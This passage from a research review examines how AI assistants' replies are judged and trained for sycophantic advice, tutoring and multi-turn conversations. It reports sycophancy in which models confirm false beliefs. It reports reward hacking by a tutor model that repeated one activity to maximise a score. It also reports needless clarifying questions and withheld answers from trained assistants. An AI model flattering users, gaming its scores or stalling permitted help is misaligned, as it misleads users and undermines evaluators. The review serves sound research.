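It is also unclear how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report removing one change at a time to see which mattered. It also did not report any measured harm to users. It described behaviour such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, and warned that this could affect people's mental health or make them too reliant on the model. Harm is a reasonable inference from that behaviour, but these accounts don't show how many people acted on such replies or what happened to them.

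### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Controlled experiments give better evidence of how such replies affect people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

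The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. One version of the model affirmed what they had done and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the affirming version felt about 1.04 points more in the right and were about 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 0.46 points higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

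The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. Participants also wrote messages to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 50% of the messages written after sycophantic advice contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% after critical advice. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence.

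These experiments measured people's judgements and intentions, not whether they repaired the relationship. In the imagined disputes, a large group of people had already judged that the person whose role the participant took was at fault, so an apology was probably appropriate. In the real conflicts there was no such verdict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also compared affirming models with disapproving ones, without a neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often interpreted neutral replies as agreement.

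In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and followed them for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day. Session after session, people rated the sycophantic version as more helpful, felt better after using it and intended more strongly to follow its advice.

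By the end, however, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though satisfaction was an exploratory measure. They didn't spend less time with others or become less intellectually humble. The difference seems to come from comparing other people with the AI, because users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did. This suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may come from comparing the sycophantic model with a critical one.

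Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic style, usually because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging style were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A judge who picks a favourite reply may therefore be using different criteria from those the developer has in mind.

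Another month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), compared an AI that tried to build a relationship with the user with one that avoided doing so. The relationship-building AI improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the other, but this benefit shrank over the sessions and did not lead to better emotional or social health. A developer who took the improved mood as a sign of lasting benefit would have been wrong.

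### When pleasing advice still helps

Sycophantic language doesn't always mean bad advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary language model was measurably sycophantic, but people who consulted it made more accurate choices on average when there was a correct answer. Their choices also became more alike, whereas an AI that only repeated each person's opinion should have pushed them apart. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence. The experiment also gave little sign that users' choices would push developers towards more harmful flattery, a more hopeful result than the 54.6% in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. The paper cautions that politics and conflicts between groups may be different.

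The information in a reply can outweigh its flattery, especially when the user can compare the advice with facts. People also don't accept everything they read. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. This gives users some protection, but it also means that a plausible justification makes advice more persuasive, and training can make justifications sound more plausible without improving the advice.

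Warmth and substance can also change separately. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented descriptions of users' personalities and backgrounds. The models became more emotionally validating, but when giving personal advice they also became more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates they became more open to the user's position, and in a longer test with one model, rebuttals based on the user's personal experience made it abandon its own position more often. An AI judge scored the replies and no one followed the advice, so the study measures how the models behaved, not whether their advice helped or harmed anyone.

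Reassurance can also be the right answer. Someone who has prepared well for a job interview and asks whether they are ready may only need to hear that they are. Marking down every pleasing reply would penalise accurate reassurance like this.

### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They called it disempowerment when a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. They couldn't follow people after the conversation, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could have this effect. An AI classifier rated each conversation so that no researcher had to read it.

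Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports a severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for example when Claude confirmed a user's speculative theory with words like "CONFIRMED". The rate for actions was about 1 in 6,000. In a typical case, Claude wrote complete messages for a user to send to a partner or relative. These rates measure risk, not how many people were harmed.

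Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, but the share was well below average where the text suggested that someone had acted against their values. In about 50 conversations the researchers describe, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

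This resembles the drop between immediate and hindsight ratings in Liang and colleagues' shop, but it is weaker evidence. Different people gave the high and low ratings, so it doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The classifier often identified harmful actions from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are more likely to give a thumbs down. People who sent a message and were happy with the result would be less likely to appear in this group, as would people who regretted it but never told Claude. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users.

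Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them were an exception, because they still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. In about 50 such cases, people ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted supposed conspirators, and most continued to believe what Claude had confirmed. Asking them for a rating a month later might not have helped, because hindsight ratings work only when people can recognise a bad outcome and connect it to the advice. A buyer can see that a television isn't 8K, but a user who believes in a conspiracy may take a broken friendship as further proof of it.

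Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose the best answer. Choosing from more answers, which selects more strongly for what the reward model scores highly, barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The AI grader that classified the replies was inconsistent, so the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than measured.

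This reward model therefore did not show the preference found in users' thumbs ratings, perhaps because its training also covered honesty and harmlessness. But it also did not reliably choose the safer reply when one was available. Sharma and colleagues suggest training reward models explicitly on whether a reply leaves users better able to judge and act for themselves.

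## Tutoring, where a finished answer can replace the learning

A tutor's reply can be correct in every line and still leave the student worse off, because it does the work the student needed to practise. Bad advice, by contrast, usually contains something false or one-sided that a judge with the right facts could object to.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report a trial at a high school in Turkey. In one practice problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. An assistant could give the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and show the steps, or it could ask what the student knows about the slopes of parallel lines. Nvidia's correctness scale reserves top marks for a completed task, so on a literal reading only the full solution could earn them.

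This makes tutoring a cleaner case than unclear requests or personal advice. The judge knows what the student asked for and can check the algebra, so a misread request or a false claim can't explain a misleading grade. The outcome is what the student can later do alone, which a teacher can measure with an exam.

### Practice scores and exam scores

Bastani and colleagues' trial involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

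The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, the same interface with much longer instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Those instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

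| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and each AI group's score is the average for students with books plus the estimated effect of the AI. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. In a simpler pre-registered comparison that did not adjust for students' earlier grades, the exam loss was about 11%.

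GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did no better on the exam than students with books. A developer who looked only at practice scores would have thought GPT Base was useful, although it harmed learning, and that GPT Tutor was excellent, although it made no measurable difference to learning.

GPT Base's instructions described its goal as tutoring but also told it to follow the student's instructions carefully. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?"

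The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* examines whether GPT-4's mistakes caused the damage. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer to each problem ten times, and its mistakes lowered practice scores. But when it tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problem. They might have done worse if they had studied and absorbed that method. Arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, although high-school students should catch arithmetic errors more easily. Both results suggest that students copied the answers without working through them. The evidence is indirect, but it implies that a more accurate model could raise practice scores further without preventing the harm to learning.

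In a survey straight after the exam, students who had used GPT Base rated their learning and performance no lower than the students with books rated theirs. Those who had used GPT Tutor believed they had performed better than the students with books, although they had not. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time for an AI assistant than the students with books were, by about two minutes for GPT Base and nearly four for GPT Tutor. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment lowered their ratings once they learned that a product was unsuitable, but students who don't notice that they have learned less have no reason to lower theirs.

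The trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes. The exam came at the end of the same session, so it didn't measure what students remembered months later. GPT-4 is also an old model now. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but that tells us little about the models of late 2026.

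### When a student is ready for less help

A tutor who always holds back can also fail, by not helping a student who is stuck. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, presents TutorMoments, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI tutors fit their help to the moment. For the benchmark, 27 experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real sessions between human tutors and children in grades 2 to 7. They marked moments when a child needed scaffolding (temporary support, such as breaking a problem into steps) and moments when a child was ready for a harder demand, such as explaining why an answer is correct. When teachers disagreed about a moment, Ai2, the research institute that led the project, took the majority view.

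In one session, a child said they could do a new problem without help, but the tutor walked them through every step. A teacher called this over-scaffolding, which means removing more of the thinking than the situation requires. The tutor's guiding questions might look like good teaching if judged on their own.

The researchers cut the transcripts at 520 marked moments, half of each kind, and had seven AI models continue as the tutor for three replies while another model played the child. The plain instructions were only to use everything the tutor knew about great tutoring. The detailed instructions covered when to support a student and when to challenge one. The table gives the share of moments each tutor handled well under plain and then detailed instructions.

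| Tutor | Supports a child who needs it | Challenges a child who is ready | Avoids over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| GPT 5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

Tutors got credit for support or a challenge only if they did not also over-scaffold, which is partly why GPT 5.5 scored so low even with children who needed help. The researchers had asked teachers to flag moments that tutors handled badly, so the figures for human tutors are not a fair standard of good tutoring.

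The models could do much better than they did by default. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness explains the default behavior, but they did not test this. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the replies, and in a check against teachers' descriptions it found only 55% of the occasions when a human tutor had challenged a child. The low figures under plain instructions may therefore be underestimates, although the same classifier found plenty of challenges after the instructions changed.

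The detailed instructions also came close to describing the scoring rules. Because the scoring allowed both support and a challenge, a tutor could score well by offering both every time. Claude Opus 4.8 may have done something like this, because its mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment by about the same amount under either set of instructions. No children were taught with these replies, so the benchmark measures agreement with teachers, not learning.

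To grade a hint properly, a judge has to consider whether the particular student needs one. Many tutoring benchmarks leave this out and reward tutors for withholding the answer, which replaces a bias towards answers with the opposite bias.

### Students who skip the hints

Guidance works only if the student follows it. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared four tutoring benchmarks with five collections of chats between real students and educational chatbots, more than 9,000 chats in all. In the benchmarks, the tutor opens the conversation and the student generally cooperates until the problem is solved. Real students opened the chat and left when they liked. They took up the chatbot's hints and questions less often than the benchmark students did, and frequently bypassed them to pursue their own goals. In one example, the chatbot kept guiding until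 the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

A judge who assumes that the student will cooperate therefore overrates hints. Suppose that a student who works through a hint has a 70% chance of solving a similar problem alone next week. A student who reads a full solution has a 50% chance, and one who ignores the hint and leaves has a 30% chance. If a share u of students follow the hint, its value is

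0.7u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.4u

This exceeds 0.5 only if more than half of the students follow it. With less cooperative students, the full solution is better even when judged by what they learn.

Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing a hint isn't necessarily harmful, because the student may want something the chatbot hasn't understood. A student who has solved the problem and wants to check the result needs the answer, and a question about slopes would only waste their time. Researchers who study help-seeking distinguish asking for just enough help to continue from handing over the whole task, but the message "What is the answer?" could be either.

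*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, also found that direct help was the norm in a university course on artificial intelligence. Students used GPT-4o-mini for programming assignments, and the model's only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." Of its 14,637 replies to 203 students, 55% gave a complete solution, 40% explained an approach, and only 0.3% gave a hint.

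Yet the level of help did little to predict students' scores on three later exams, which they took without AI. Earlier results and the kinds of messages students sent explained 12% to 30% of the variation in scores. Adding the average level of help explained only one or two percentage points more, which was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against harm than it may seem. Almost every student received a lot of help, so there were few lightly helped students for comparison, and the study had no group without AI. Adjusting for students' messages may also have hidden part of any effect, if the level of help changes what students ask next. After an explanation, students most often asked about a concept (41%), whereas after a complete solution they most often asked the model to write something else (30%). Lee and colleagues say their results don't show that the level of help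 has no effect on learning.

Some AI help does teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive help with maths problems written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but the difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant.

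Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in their survey, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, that AI tutors can improve learning, but that the benefit depends on how the tutor teaches, how engaged the student is and how researchers measure learning. Of the 88 studies they coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured a later result for the learner or the task.

### A teaching score as a training target

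Tutors tuned to give direct answers can score high on solving the task and low on teaching quality, according to research that Adak and colleagues cite. Grading the teaching instead is an obvious remedy, but it's unclear who should do the grading. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) compared teachers' and students' reactions to AI comments on more than 20,000 drafts of English essays. It found that both groups mostly approved of the comments, but that their opinions of individual comments did not significantly overlap.

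The goals of solving problems and teaching students also conflict. In simulated training that Adak and colleagues describe, a stronger reward for solving the problem quickly made tutors give away more solutions, while stricter teaching requirements led students to finish fewer problems. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) offers developers a penalty weight for adjusting the balance between the two goals, but they still have to know which balance leads to the most learning.

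A teaching score can also fail in the same way as a helpfulness grade. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, designed a score for plans of five learning activities. For each activity, the AI tutor makes five choices, such as how much support to give and what kind of task to set. The score rates how well each choice suits a description of the learner, from −1 to 1, and averages the results:

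plan score = [f(a₁, L) + f(a₂, L) + f(a₃, L) + f(a₄, L) + f(a₅, L)] ÷ 5

Here a₁ to a₅ are the activities, L is the description of the learner, and f is the rating for one activity. L stays the same throughout, as if the learner gained nothing from the earlier activities. Each term can then reach its maximum separately, so repeating the highest-rated activity five times always gets the highest possible score, even if the ratings become more accurate.

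The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on plans with the highest possible scores. It then repeated the same choices in all five activities for every learner tested, including 200 it had not seen in training. On the 30 cases where the original tutor, a Gemini model, had scored worst, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But the average rating of those cases by 31 people with education degrees, who didn't know which plans had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

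An average score can also rise while one of its components falls. The trained model gave all 200 new learners repeated practice, whatever they already knew. Its score for choosing the type of task fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but its overall score rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because it scored higher on the other four choices.

Repetition was probably not the only reason for the lower ratings. The trained model also took almost all its explanations word for word from a stock of 100 general phrases, so its plans no longer referred to the learner. Raters who complained of repetition gave lower ratings, averaging 2.2 against 3.2 from those who didn't, but the study can't fully separate the two causes. The score may also have been a poor measure from the start, because before the model was trained, raters liked its lowest-scoring plans as much as its highest-scoring ones. But 90% of those early ratings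 were 4 or 5, which left little room to tell good plans from bad. The raters also judged plans for invented learners, so their ratings are opinions about teaching, not measurements of learning.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz then rescored the plans for a learner who progresses from one activity to the next. Repetition was no longer usually the best plan. The trained model's lead over the original tutor shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, but the plans that the raters had marked down still scored higher. Knox and colleagues' proof that grading one step at a time can be safe holds only if each grade reflects the learner's actual situation and everything that follows from it. The rescoring didn't meet this condition because it moved every learner forward on a fixed schedule, whether or not the activities would have taught them anything.

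## Training on what happens in later turns

Developers can find out what a reply leads to by continuing the conversation and scoring the result. People are too slow and expensive to do this for every reply during training, so most methods use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The best known is CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues trained with the multiturn-aware reward that favoured the clarifying question in their coding example.

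### How CollabLLM scores a reply

The method has five steps:

1. Take a conversation up to the user's latest message and have the assistant write a reply.
2. Let the user simulator and the assistant continue for up to w more turns.
3. Score the whole conversation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the same reply and average the scores.
5. Train the assistant to make replies with high averages more likely.

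The average from step 4 is the multiturn-aware reward (MR):

MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h + m + f | g)]

Here m is the reply and h is the conversation before it. The user's goal is g, which the simulator has and the assistant does not. The future turns, f, differ from one simulation to the next, and E is the average over them. R* is the conversation-level reward, which Wu and colleagues approximate with three terms:

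R* ≈ task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the assistant's final work with a reference. It measures whether a maths answer is correct, whether code passes its tests, and how closely a document's wording matches a target article, using the BLEU score. The second term penalises length by λ per token, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge grades interactivity from 0 to 1. The top mark on the researchers' scale is for an assistant that is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions".

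Suppose a user asks for some code, the assistant replies with a clarifying question, and three simulations follow. With λ = 0.0005, the value used for code, the scores might be:

| Simulated conversation | Task success | Length penalty | Interactivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Correct code, 1,200 tokens | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Failed code, 1,600 tokens | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

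The question gets a score of 0.8, the average, even though it contains no code. Training favours the question over an immediate answer if the answer's simulations average less than 0.8.

The experiments used a w of 2 and three simulations per reply. GPT-4o-mini played the user and was told to make occasional mistakes, such as misspellings and wrong dates. The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. GPT-4o first wrote several candidate replies at each turn of conversations covering 500 problems per task, and the researchers ranked them by multiturn-aware reward. They then trained Llama on the best replies, or used DPO to train it on pairs of better and worse replies. In a further "online" stage, Llama wrote its own replies and the researchers scored them with new simulations, again without human labelling.

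### What the training improved

Wu and colleagues compared CollabLLM with ordinary Llama and with Llama prompted to ask clarifying questions. The table includes two of CollabLLM's four versions, one trained with online DPO and the other with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Measure | Ordinary Llama | Prompted to ask | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 13.0% |
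| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Document BLEU (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 38.5 |
| Interactivity on documents (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 | 78 |

The paper's headline result is an 18.5% improvement in task performance, the average of three relative gains for online DPO over the prompted model: 32.0% in maths, 18.2% in code and 5.1% in documents. In absolute terms, the gains are 4, 2 and 1.8 points, and the trained assistant still fails more than 80% of the maths and coding problems. The maths gain amounts to eight problems out of 200, which could easily be chance. But all four versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, so the evidence that training helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. Conversations with the online DPO version were also 8% to 18% shorter.

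Interactivity rose far more, by 46.3% on average, but this is weaker evidence because interactivity was part of the reward. In document writing, it may have been the main part. BLEU rose by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, while interactivity rose by 0.30. The formula weights the two equally, so the gain in interactivity added about seventeen times as much to the reward as the gain in BLEU.

In a separate experiment on document writing, Wu and colleagues tested whether looking ahead matters. They trained versions of the assistant on three immediate rewards: an AI judge's helpfulness grade, the task score alone, and the task score combined with length and interactivity. All three did worse than the multiturn-aware reward on BLEU, length and interactivity. The combined reward is the most informative comparison because it has the same three terms as the multiturn-aware reward but no simulated turns.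 Simulating further ahead generally helped, and the researchers chose two turns as the best balance between benefit and computation.

The helpfulness judge's prompt described the user's intent, which an ordinary annotator wouldn't have been told, but the judge's grade was still a worse training target than the simulations. Apparently, a judge can be told what the user wants and still grade the reply on what it already contains.

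### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with ordinary Llama, the prompted version or CollabLLM for at least eight turns, without knowing which one. They rated the conversation every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the whole experience from 1 to 10.

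The researchers report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People finished 10.4% faster with it than with ordinary Llama and 15.6% faster than with the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. Among CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of ordinary Llama's users. Ratings of ordinary Llama fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the other two assistants rose over time. Grades of the first reply could not have revealed this difference. Some people complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

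This is better evidence than simulated users provide, but the set-up favoured an assistant that asks questions. Before the conversation, participants wrote notes answering at least six questions about their topic. The instructions told them not to paste all the notes into the chat at once and to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. They therefore had detailed answers ready and a reason to hold them back. In Google's second study of health conversations, by contrast, people could reply as they liked, and only one of ten directly answered the assistant's questions. The Mechanical Turk participants also rated their own documents, and most of them probably had no further use for what they wrote.

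### More questions, including unnecessary ones

Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous, to see whether the new behaviour carried over to other tasks. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents, goes home, and is later tucked into bed. "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to the family leaving the zoo or the grandparents leaving the child.

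| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Ordinary Llama | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

The training more than tripled the share of ambiguous questions on which the assistant asked for clarification. It also nearly tripled the share of clear questions on which the assistant failed to answer directly, from 9.6% to 27.7%. Wu and colleagues describe accuracy on clear questions as still high, and CollabLLM has the best average across the two kinds of question, but that average weights them equally. CollabLLM chooses the right action more often than ordinary Llama only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. If users mostly ask clear questions, the training would make the assistant worse unless a wrong guess did much more harm than an unnecessary question.

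The cause may be that nearly all the training tasks began with missing details. The simulated users were designed to withhold them, so the assistant had little chance to learn that some requests are already complete.

### Dividing one result among several turns

CollabLLM gives each reply its own score by simulating what follows it. With three simulations of two turns each, grading one reply requires up to six extra exchanges. Finishing each conversation once and giving every turn the same final score takes less computation, but it makes it harder to work out which turns helped or hurt the outcome, a problem called credit assignment.

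Suppose an assistant asks who is coming to Portugal, gives a wrong train time, corrects it when the user objects, and ends with a good plan. If all its turns share the final score, the wrong train time gets as much credit as the useful question. Training on thousands of conversations should partly correct this, since mistakes are more common in conversations that fail, but learning is slow. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, warns that a reward at the end can give the last step too much credit and the important earlier decisions too little.

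Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, propose a method called ITPO that infers a score for each turn from final results alone. It needs only a set of finished conversations, each with a score between 0 and 1. A second model starts as a copy of the assistant, and the score of turn k is

r_k = β × log(probability of reply k under the second model ÷ its probability under a fixed reference model)

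where β is a constant. DPO scores replies with a similar ratio, but here the scores of all K turns have to add up to a prediction of how the conversation ended:

predicted result = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_1 + … + r_K))

Training adjusts the second model until its predictions match the actual results. Replies that tend to appear in successful conversations then get higher scores, even though no one graded them.

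The scale of these scores drifts during training, so a normalised version uses them only to divide up the final score:

reward for turn k = final score × e^(r_k/η) ÷ (e^(r_1/η) + … + e^(r_K/η))

With a final score of 0.9 and η set to 1, three turns that score 1, 0 and 0 get rewards of 0.52, 0.19 and 0.19. A smaller η gives more of the reward to the best turn, while a very large one divides it almost equally. If the final score is 0, every turn gets 0, including those that were fine.

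Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on three tasks with a larger Qwen model simulating the user. The table compares ways of distributing the final score under one training algorithm.

| Measure | Before training | Same score for every turn | Random split | Normalised ITPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers correct | 25.8% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Document BLEU | 25.0 | 37.4 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
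| Medical diagnosis score (0–100) | 25.5 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 69.2 |

Training on the final result produced most of the improvement in documents and diagnosis, and better credit assignment added three to eight points. Normalised ITPO also helped with two other training algorithms, though with one of them the maths score rose only from 26.8% to 27.2%. The paper's 34.4% figure for maths is for a combined score that penalises length, and much of that gain came from shortening conversations from about 1,440 tokens to 620. The maths task is called tutoring, but it measures whether the assistant gets the right answer, not whether a student learns.

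To check the inferred scores, three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Normalised ITPO agreed with 48 of these 64 choices, where chance would give 16. In one maths example, it soon gave the highest score to the first turn, in which the assistant resolved an ambiguity. But Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read the conversations as a judge, agreed with 58 choices. In the training experiments, ITPO beat a much weaker AI judge, which the researchers used to save time and money. A strong judge that reads the finished conversation might therefore assign credit better than ITPO, though at a higher cost.

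ITPO also learns from association. It can find that questions about dates tend to appear in successful conversations, but it doesn't test whether those conversations would have succeeded without the questions. CollabLLM comes closer to testing this because it can compare different replies from the same starting point.

### The user's next message as evidence

A user's next message often shows how the last reply went. "No, I meant the other file" points to a particular mistake, while a final score shows only that something went wrong. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen et al., 2026) introduces Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), a method that uses this evidence to train customer-service agents.

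The language model that plays the customer writes each message together with a private label for what the customer is doing. The label gives the assistant's previous turn a reaction score:

- +1 if the customer confirms something, supplies information the assistant asked for, or ends the conversation satisfied
- 0 if the message is vague or invalid
- −1 if the customer asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind

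Several conversations start from the same request. FACA compares each reaction score with the others at the same turn number, and each final result with the other final results. In both cases it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. The credit for a turn is then

credit = final result + 0.5 × reaction

Suppose half the conversations succeed and half the reactions at a given turn are positive, so that each part is either +1 or −1, with the reaction given half weight. A turn with a good reaction gets 1.5 in a successful conversation and −0.5 in a failed one. A turn with a bad reaction gets 0.5 or −1.5. The final result still matters more, but a useful question in a failed conversation is penalized less than the mistake that ruined it. If only one conversation in eight succeeds, a failure subtracts just 0.38, and the useful question gets +0.12.

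This also helps when every conversation from a request succeeds or every one fails. The final results are then equal, so the model can't learn from them, but the reactions may still differ. Over all of training, 39% of groups had equal final results for the smaller of the two models in the experiments, and 31% did for the larger.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on airline and retail tasks and tested them on nine sets of tasks that also covered telecoms and banking. A program checked whether the customer's problem had been solved. Compared with training on final results alone, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14B model.

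Almost all of the larger model's gain came from two telecoms tests, where its success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. Its average gain on the other seven tests was about 0.4 points, and two of the three retail scores fell. The smaller model gained about 2.7 points on those seven tests.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what the customer can see. In telecoms, the customer changes settings on their own phone, and their next message reports whether the connection works. An airline customer can't see whether the assistant changed the booking correctly, and may thank it for a mistake. The same limit would apply to much personal advice, where the user's next message comes long before the consequences.

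Three control experiments with the 8B model support the idea that the content of the reactions matters. Average success was 39.4% with correct reactions and 34.7% with none. It fell to 33.9% when the researchers attached each reaction to the wrong turn, to 32.7% when they made the reactions random, and to 15.1% when they reversed them. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Real customers don't label their messages, so a company would have to infer the labels from the text, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. Some labels would also be unfair, because a customer who changes their mind lowers the score of the previous turn even if the assistant did nothing wrong.

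Researchers are developing similar methods for agents that carry out tasks in simulated environments. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) compares an agent's choices with those the same model would make with extra guidance, and uses the differences to adjust each turn's share of the credit. Unlike FACA, this method never turns blame for a failure into credit. A 7B model trained with it completed 89.1% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. *VETTA* (2026) separates the credit for a whole turn from the credit for the tokens within it. In ALFWorld the agent receives its goal at the start, so success there is weak evidence that an agent can handle users who leave things out.

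### Reward models that compare whole conversations

Another approach keeps the ordinary reward model but changes its training data. In MUSIC, Li and colleagues start with the usual pairs of conversations, which differ only in the last turn, and add pairs that differ over several turns.

The researchers take the opening of an existing conversation and have Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. The assistant responds normally in the better version. For the worse one, Gemini first rewrites each user message as a similar but different request, then answers that request well. The researchers keep only the user's original message, so the assistant appears to give a polished answer to something the user didn't ask.

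This closely resembles a confident answer based on a misreading, so training on these pairs could teach a model to score such answers lower. But the pairs weren't designed to compare a clarifying question with a guess, and neither version has an outcome beyond the text.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model, Gemma-2-9B, on about 73,000 ordinary pairs and 31,000 of the new ones. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which mainly tests judgements of single replies, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. They then had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and let the reward model choose one. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those produced with a reward model trained without the new pairs, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates.

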